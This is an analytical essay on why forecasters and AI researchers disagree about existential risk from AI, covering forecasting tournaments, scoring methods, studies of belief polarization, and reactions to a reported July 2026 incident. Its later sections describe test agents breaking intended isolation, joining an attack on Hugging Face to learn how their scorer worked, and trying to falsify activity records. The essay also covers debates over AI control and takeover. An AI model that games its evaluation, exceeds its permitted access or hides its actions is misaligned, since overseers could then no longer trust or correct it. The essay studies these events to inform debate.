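People who reason differently can still compare their forecasting records, but only once the outcomes are known. Anyone can score election forecasts the next morning, and after enough elections the better forecasters stand out. Someone who gave a probability in 2023 for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 may have to wait 77 years for a score, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to calculate it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes," meaning that it is also hard to find earlier events that could stand in for the final result.

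### Why quiet years teach so little

Each year without a catastrophe is slight evidence for the skeptics' view. If the risk is the same every year from 2023 to 2100, the concerned person's 20% estimate works out to about 0.29% a year, and the skeptic's 0.12% to about 0.0016% a year. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 98.6% on the concerned person's estimate and 99.99% on the skeptic's, a likelihood ratio of about 1.014. Someone who initially gave the two estimates equal credence would, after those five years, raise their credence in the skeptic's by less than half a percentage point.

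Waiting longer wouldn't do much to settle the disagreement. Even 77 years without a catastrophe would shift the odds toward the skeptic by a factor of only 1.25, because the concerned person also thought humanity would probably survive.

Few concerned people expect the risk to be constant, though. Many expect most of it to come in the few years when AI overtakes humans. If someone puts all of their 20% on one five-year period and no catastrophe occurs, the evidence favors the skeptic by the same factor of 1.25, but after five years instead of 77. The concerned person's estimate for the rest of the century also falls to almost nothing. The two would then agree about the future risk, but the evidence would barely show whose estimate for those five years had been right.

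Years without a catastrophe are strong evidence only against people who were nearly sure one would happen. If someone gave a 90% chance of catastrophe in those five years and none occurred, the evidence would favor the skeptic by a factor of 10. Evidence also builds against someone who keeps predicting a new dangerous period after the last one passes, but slowly. After four such periods, each given a 20% chance of catastrophe, it favors the skeptic by a factor of about 2.4.

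The absence of a catastrophe in the years before the dangerous period is no evidence for either side, since both expected it. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about deaths caused by AI so far in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Extrapolating from those deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would be based on today's technology, not the future systems that people worry about.

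### What forecasters got right and wrong

If long-run forecasts can't be scored, perhaps forecasters can be judged on their short-run ones. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first accuracy results from its 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters had tried to persuade each other. By then, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

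| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

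The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would together favor the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models, so the actual factor should be much smaller.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. In these cases, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

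Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Neither side can currently claim that the better forecasters agree with it. This doesn't prove that good judgment about the near future is useless for the distant future, because the participants differed so little in accuracy that any link would have been hard to detect, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI.

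Other records are just as inconclusive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, most of them fairly worried about AI, on forecasts for the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and this half did no better or worse than those who expected it later. The median forecast was almost exactly right about AI's score on a very hard mathematics test (40%, against an actual 40.7%) but far too low for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion, against an actual $30.4 billion).

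In another case, superforecasters did better by expecting less of AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked for predictions about a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median superforecaster had predicted 16% for the AI group and the median virologist 40%. But these groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

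Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after forecasters saw the trial's results, and the range of estimates narrowed. Some of that narrowing may have come from forecasters seeing each other's forecasts rather than the results. But this risk was only a few years away, and the trial directly measured one of its causes. Skeptics and the concerned have found no comparable test for the risk of extinction.

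### Agreement about importance but not about danger

Views on how much AI will matter have moved closer together. In spring 2026, panelists in Wave 8 of the LEAP survey rated how important AI will be by 2040, repeating a question from the first wave nine months earlier. They used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 of the century (such as electricity), and level 9 of the millennium (such as agriculture). Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

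The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. That roughly halved the gap between the groups, from 0.36 to 0.17. Although both averages rose, 11% of participants lowered their answer by more than a full level, while 15% raised it by that much.

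The superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than the experts do on some questions. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts said 2030. For artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

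Because the scale measures only the size of AI's effects, two people can both choose level 10 even if one imagines the end of disease and the other imagines human extinction. In the same wave, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Agreeing about the speed of progress wouldn't be enough to make people agree about risk either. If the median skeptic from 2023 raised their estimate fivefold, as LEAP's median expert did when assuming rapid progress instead of slow, the estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.6%, still far below 20%.

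A 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, what would happen if AI took over much of AI research. The study measured progress in "effective compute," which means how much more computing power a lab would have needed to match a newer model using older algorithms. It counted progress as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

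The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI research would speed up, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When both groups were asked to assume that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. That single test result would therefore settle most of their disagreement on this question.

It would not settle their disagreement about what happens next. The study also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. These are far smaller than the catastrophes in the LEAP survey. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors when they assumed that progress became three or even ten times faster,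 so the ratio between them stayed about the same.

Some of the remaining gap may come from disagreement about what faster progress would mean. The experts generally assumed it implied artificial general intelligence. The superforecasters were split on this, and they thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the most extreme effects. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But the two groups in the 2023 project also agreed more about how far AI would advance than about how dangerous it would be.

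### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward good forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The method divides skilled forecasters into two teams and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. The 2022 tournament used a version of this method for its long-run questions.

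The idea is that if everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to work hard on the question too. Suppose three people must each say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search. But if they know one of them always researches the question thoroughly, the other two must do the same to have a chance of matching.

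Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They rewarded one group for predicting other forecasters' answers and a second for predicting the real outcome, and gave a third no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the results very promising but leaves open whether the method works as well outside that experiment.

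AI risk is a hard case for scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' median. The argument for this method assumes that everyone who researches a question carefully expects other careful people to reach the same answer, but skeptics and the concerned have good reason to expect disagreement. A concerned researcher who has to predict the median of a team of superforecasters will score best by giving a low number, whatever their own estimate. Forecasters in a future tournament could also copy the medians from the last one, and their answers would then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

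*Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a related design by Srinivasan and colleagues, a prediction market that may close at random after any report. It pays earlier participants according to how well they predicted the last report, so nobody needs to observe the outcome. But it still rewards people for predicting someone else's opinion.

Asking people to predict opinions can also make a survey harder to interpret, as happened with LEAP. The panel's first white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. As titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress when they looked back at the end of 2030.

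Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They also think there is a 90% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and a 20% chance that most will choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The probability that "rapid" wins the vote is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the 23% they give to rapid progress itself. The survey asked for a share of the votes, which differs from both of these probabilities. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question.

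The institute corrected the wording in its report but defended the question. People in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, whereas anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. The institute also said that the error had little effect on the white paper's main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't discredit the rest of the survey. The fix that titotal suggests is to ask panelists both for their own probability and for a prediction of the vote. Researchers would then have a forecast they could score as well as a direct statement of what each expert believes. (The panel's 2026 catastrophe estimates came from other questions, so this mistake doesn't affect them.)

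### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do, but nothing similar to AI-caused extinction has happened. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by counting small impacts and applying physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, which people have reason to trust only if the forecaster has a good record on comparable questions.

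They add that no realistic record could show who is good at judging very small risks. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Both always give the true probability, except that the second never goes below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of beating the second on the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, and about a hundred million on a logarithmic score.

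Forecasting records are hard to use for choosing between a 1% chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance. They are more useful for the dispute between 20% and 0.12%. If someone gave a 20% chance to each of a hundred comparable disasters and none happened, people would soon stop trusting their forecasts. But it is hard to find a hundred disasters comparable to an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. If they had to rely on anyone, they would choose forecasting experts over AI experts. However, they wrote this before the tournament's results showed that superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall and were less accurate on AI.

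Their case also rests on a view of democracy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't qualify. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI development and set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. But a decision not to restrict AI also depends on a judgment that the danger is small enough to accept, even if nobody states a probability.

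Ezra Karger argues in his interview with 80,000 Hours that officials who hold hearings on AI's dangers already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large. Stating a probability, he says, lets others explain why they think it is too high or too low. He compares this to the way economists track expectations about inflation, although those forecasts can be checked much sooner. He concedes that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable answers about very unlikely events. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that assigning probabilities to such events can be useful for policy.

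Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks and do some good even if existential risk is negligible. They also support forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs, because people can score them. But they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. The same reader thought that policies should also be good if the risk turns out to be high.

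Another proposal is to ask experts for more than a probability. In the CSET report *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star seems to be one in three, based on those sides alone. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the person's "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, plausibility is one minus the evidence against it, and the gap between them is due to ignorance.

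Lohn represents an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. The concerned group's starting estimate of 25% in 2023 could therefore come from people who think they know nearly everything relevant (0.25, 0.75 and 0) or from people who think they know almost nothing (0.001, 0.003 and 0.996).

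By this method, the two sides could even have the same degree of belief in catastrophe. If both put it at 0.0005, a skeptic whose belief against catastrophe was 0.4995 would arrive at a probability of 0.1%, and a concerned person whose belief against it was 0.0015 would arrive at 25%. They would disagree only about the strength of the case for safety. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility and thinks the two groups' beliefs in catastrophe probably did differ, given the arguments they made.

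The results depend heavily on how analysts interpret and combine the numbers. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined belief is 32% if the rest of each view is ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn acknowledges that the inputs are still guesses. Governments also can't use high plausibility to decide which dangers to prioritize, because a claim with no evidence for or against it has a plausibility of 100%.

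Lohn recommends that officials keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe happening. An expert who says "25%, but I have almost no evidence either way" gives a government a reason to fund research, which an expert who says only "25%" does not.

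## Does new evidence push people further apart?

Research that fills the gaps in the evidence can narrow the disagreement only if people on both sides revise their views in light of the results. Some psychologists have feared that each side instead comes away from new findings more convinced than before. This fear is based largely on one famous experiment, and later work only partly supports it.

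### Judging a study by its conclusion

For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted it, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers had invented both studies, so they could swap the results. Half the students read that only the before-and-after comparison showed deterrence, and the other half read that only the comparison of neighbors did.

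Students on each side thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted and more convincing. The quality of the methods can't explain this, because students praised or criticized the same method depending on the result it had supposedly produced.

Reading the details pushed the students further apart. Those who had seen only a short statement of a result tended to move toward it, even when it was unwelcome. After reading a full description, with criticisms and replies, they moved back, because they now had something to object to. By the end, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty said they held their original views more strongly, although everyone had read the same mixed evidence.

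Judging unwelcome evidence more harshly is sometimes reasonable. Someone whose kitchen scale shows 40 kilograms for a bag of sugar should doubt the scale. Lord and colleagues accepted this, but they objected that the students discounted a study because of what they already believed, then treated the remaining evidence as a reason to believe it more strongly, which counts the original belief twice. Similarly, a skeptic can fairly doubt an incredible report about an AI system, but can't then count that report as evidence that AI is safe.

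The experiment's weak point is that it relied on students to say how much their views had shifted, which people are not very good at judging. When Arthur Miller and colleagues revisited the design in 1993, they found polarization in people's reports of their own change, but not when the researchers compared attitudes before and after. The evidence that people assess studies unevenly is therefore stronger than the evidence that reading them drives people apart.

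Skill at reasoning may not help. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks effective because 223 is the biggest number, but only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice this.

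Other participants saw the same kind of table, but with data on whether cities that banned concealed handguns had less crime. They did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 45 percentage points among the most numerate and 25 among the rest. Kahan thinks numerate people accept a quick answer when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't.

Attempts to replicate this finding have had mixed results. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand point out that experiments like this can't easily separate party loyalty from ordinary prior beliefs, because people's politics correlate with their existing beliefs about guns. Kahan's result also concerns a subject that already divided Americans by party, so it may not apply to a dispute between forecasters and AI researchers. But it is a good reason not to assume that superforecasters or machine learning experts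 are immune to the effect.

### The search for a backfire effect

A stronger claim is that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that American conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. This became known as the backfire effect.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for more examples in five experiments, in which more than 10,100 people read corrections on 52 issues, many chosen because they divided the parties. They found no correction that reliably backfired. People generally moved toward the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock then ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, including one based on the 1979 study,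 and also found no backlash.

These results are encouraging, but shared evidence may still not close the gap between the two sides. If both shift their views in the same direction by a similar amount, they remain about as far apart as before. People can also accept a correction without changing their broader opinion. A skeptic may believe that an AI system deceived its testers and still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%.

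Another possibility is that certain kinds of people hardly respond to evidence at all. Political psychologists have argued for decades over whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both are equally rigid, or extremists on either side are the most rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together scholars who had published in support of each view. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity but could agree on only one, which was how far people move their beliefs toward new evidence.

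To keep its test fair, the team matched claims that would please the left with claims that would please the right. For example, it paired the claim that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents with the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. It also chose sources that both sides trusted about equally.

In two studies with 6,181 Americans, Bowes and colleagues found that conservatives updated slightly less than liberals, and that on most measures people with extreme views updated slightly less than moderates. The differences were tiny. The gap between conservatives and liberals was about 0.05 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen conservative would update less than a randomly chosen liberal only about 51% of the time. The studies didn't test whether anyone moved in the opposite direction from the evidence. Still, the results count against the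 idea that a dispute lasts because one side is full of people who can't change their minds.

### Can anyone change minds about AI risk?

Some evidence specific to AI comes from a public event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

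*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event. They were asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies go on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

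| How much they already knew about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew little changed their estimates most. This doesn't mean the experts were stubborn, because someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to update when they hear it again. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show a trend, though Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the counterarguments.

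The four groups had started with similar estimates, but after an hour of hearing the same arguments, the people who knew less were more worried than the people who knew more. For this gap to open, it was enough that the arguments were new to some of the audience and familiar to others, even if everyone reasoned well and was open to changing their mind. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also grew the most, by an average of 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample.

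How familiar these people already were with the arguments mattered more than how worried they were at first, since their starting estimates didn't significantly predict whose estimates would change. That is a hopeful sign for persuasion, but the audience included few people like the skeptics in the 2023 project. Its median estimate was already around 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The study also had no comparison group, one of its two authors gave the talk, and some people may have raised their estimates because the speaker had just urged them to.

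Randomized experiments avoid some of these problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction draws public concern away from present problems. The increase in worry contrasts with Field's experiment, in which short texts had no significant effect on people with training or experience in AI.

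Opinions on other distant risks seem to follow the same pattern. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two studies in which participants worked with an AI system to imagine a long-term risk as an episode in their own lives. Making the risk feel close was linked to a larger difference in attitudes toward satellites than in attitudes toward science funding, perhaps because people already had firmer opinions about funding. The researchers call their evidence only "consistent" with this explanation.

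If opinions do harden as people learn about a subject, public opinion on AI could shift quickly while expert opinion stays the same. Changing the experts' minds would then take something other than more argument, and in the summer of 2026 they had a real event to consider.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing began communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI firm Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test would score them. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their activity.

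These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the evaluator METR published on August 26. People with very different views of AI then wrote about it within days or weeks of one another. Nobody chose these writers at random or recorded their probability estimates beforehand, so their reactions are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. But they show in detail how people fit the same event into different worldviews.

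Many people concerned about catastrophic AI risk took the report as confirmation. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that the events were "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible (*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, August 29, 2026). He pointed out that some agents had tried to gain knowledge and abilities beyond what their tasks needed, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) included the attack in its account of the year since the book came out.

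Others were more surprised. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, listed five things she had got wrong before she started investigating, including the number of agents involved and their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compared the attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier and said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". On August 31, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". He was especially troubled by how the agents communicated and what he called their selflessness.

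At least one optimist changed sides. The economist Joshua Gans had expected AI to turn out well, and had argued that society should wait for evidence of serious harm before slowing it down. On August 30, after reading METR's analysis, he wrote in *It’s worse* (Gans, 2026) that this evidence had arrived, much sooner than he had imagined. He changed his mind in response to the kind of evidence he had said would change it, which is the opposite of a backfire effect, but we can't infer much from one case about how common such changes were.

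### Bad security or bad intentions?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan see AI as a normal technology. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 14, 2026), they regard the attack as mainly a security failure. In their view, OpenAI didn't take adequate precautions, and known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the attack. They want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. But they disagree with security specialists who think decades-old methods are enough. They think more capable agents will need better controls that nobody has yet developed.

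They also admitted several mistakes. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute focused on what happens when people deploy AI, and they now think they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as hacking.

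They kept their main view and even found some support for it. They have long argued that dangerous behavior will appear gradually, giving society time to respond. They noted that the agents' behavior became public while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm" and bad at hiding what they had done.

Cotra drew the opposite conclusion from the same clumsiness. She thought the agents had hardly tried to hide from people because they were focused on fooling an automated scorer. If later agents did try to deceive human investigators, they could probably do much better, and the public might not get such a clear warning again.

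Critics of the industry objected instead to how AI systems were being described. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argued on November 3 that words like "rogue" draw attention to the model and away from the managers who decided how to build and test it. They warned that investigators who adopt this language could end up building OpenAI's defense for it. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) likewise argued that using the word unhelpfully treats software as human. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, Zitron (2026) argued that the September warnings made badly programmed cloud software sound like an unstoppable force and left out harms that chatbots had already done.

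The sharpest dispute about language was over a popular retelling of the incident. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, described three secret "AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI over three months. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to this description and quoted Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, making a similar objection. Yet Seth agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that companies need much better testing. He and Patel disagreed far more about what to call the agents' behavior than about whether it had happened.

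Some critics went further than the evidence allows. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) wrote in October that the agents had not been "cheating" or "hacking" but had followed a logical path that OpenAI failed to block. OpenAI did fail to block it, which explains how the attack was possible. But Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it went beyond their assigned tasks, so their participation was not an accident.

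Attributing the attack to negligence isn't entirely reassuring, either. Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics and concerned people disagree partly about how well society will respond to the dangers of advanced AI. A skeptic who relied on companies to be careful therefore has less reason for a low risk estimate, even if they learned nothing new from the attack about the goals of AI systems.

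### What officials and the public made of it

Officials responded quickly, but mostly by opening investigations. Members of Congress were demanding urgent action before METR had published anything, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of states had opened inquiries, and the attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana had each opened their own, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

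When one company's software broke into another's, officials described the incident differently. Josh Hawley, the chairman of the Senate subcommittee, announced an investigation into hacking and the "existential risk" of AI products, while the attorneys general of Alabama and Montana announced investigations into a data breach. The difference partly reflects their jobs, since state attorneys general have laws to enforce about data breaches but none about human extinction. We also can't tell from an investigation how likely the officials think a catastrophe is, because even an official who put the risk at one in a million would have good reason to investigate the break-in.

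The attack seems to have affected the public mainly by making people readier to react to later events. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that warnings about AI before 2026 had raised some public concern, which then faded. In his account, the attack and a series of AI breakthroughs made people more receptive, so Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September caused much more alarm than earlier resignations had.

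Some people who looked closely did not come to share the alarm. On September 12, in *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) discussed an essay in which Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. Ronacher agreed with all of Amodei's observations and most of his concerns but still strongly opposed the essay. He worried more about what AI is doing to the people who depend on it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another than of AI killing everyone.

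### Did the incident settle the best crux?

Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics in the 2023 project were typically unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The July attack, three years later, was a real demonstration of something alarming, and METR, the group named in the project's best crux, investigated it.

But the incident didn't meet the terms of that crux, which requires a finding that leading models can, outside the laboratory, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The agents did get into outside systems in July, which arguably goes some way toward acquiring resources. METR's investigators didn't conclude that the agents could copy themselves or survive a shutdown attempt, but their report covered the agents' behavior and reasoning, not these abilities. The attack wound down after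 many of the agents' runs ended. In September, Ronacher wrote that he thought agents were nowhere near copying themselves onto other computers to survive, although he considered it possible.

Cotra's forecast is closer to what the question covers. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, covert operation that their developer doesn't control. That might still not count, because she imagines the operation inside an AI company, and the question is about systems that avoid shutdown outside a controlled environment. The question doesn't close for at least another three years.

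There seems to be no published follow-up with the 2023 skeptics, so we don't know whether they changed their estimates. They hadn't said they would do so after an event like this one. The median skeptic expected to go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found all three abilities, and a skeptic who made exactly that change would still look unworried to most of the concerned. Gans, Kapoor and Narayanan were not in the project, so their changes of mind don't show whether the 2023 skeptics changed theirs.

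### Three reasons for a divided reading

People may have read the attack differently because they started from different priors. If both sides gave it a likelihood ratio of 3, the concerned person's estimate would rise from 20% to 43% and the skeptic's from 0.12% to 0.36%. The first person would probably write an alarmed essay, and the second would feel that little had changed. If different priors were the only cause, everyone's estimates would have moved in the same direction. That roughly fits the published reactions, since several writers became more worried and nobody seems to have decided that the attack made AI look much safer.

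But priors can't explain why Cotra and Kapoor disagree about what the attack means. The attack itself is ambiguous. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 if careless testing would have led to an attack like this whether or not AI is heading toward catastrophe, but much higher if the attack shows that agents form dangerous aims of their own when they work together.

The facts that would decide between these readings are hard to establish. Mowshowitz thought the agents had done strange things that nobody trained them to do, while Patel reports that OpenAI had been training one model to collaborate with other agents and to keep going when a task seemed impossible. Both could be right, because training a model to cooperate is different from training it to cooperate on an attack, but Patel's report makes the agents' teamwork easier to explain. Wijk and colleagues had little time to review over a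 thousand very long transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read them. OpenAI also excluded a later break-in to its own systems from the investigation.

Better evidence could remove some of this ambiguity. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan think control can keep up if companies invest in it. Testing increasingly capable agents under strong controls would show which view is closer to the truth, at least for the agents tested.

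Biased assessment is the hardest explanation to check, because to an observer it looks much like an honest difference in priors. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston reduced this bias by asking people whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Telling people to be fair and unbiased made little difference.

Both sides can try this with the July incident by imagining that the agents had noticed they could reach one another, reported the problem to OpenAI's staff and gone back to work. A skeptic who dismisses the real attack as an artifact of a badly designed test should ask whether they would also have dismissed this result, or cited it as proof that AI is safe. A concerned person should ask whether they would have lowered their estimate of the risk, or suspected that the agents behaved well only because they knew someone was watching.

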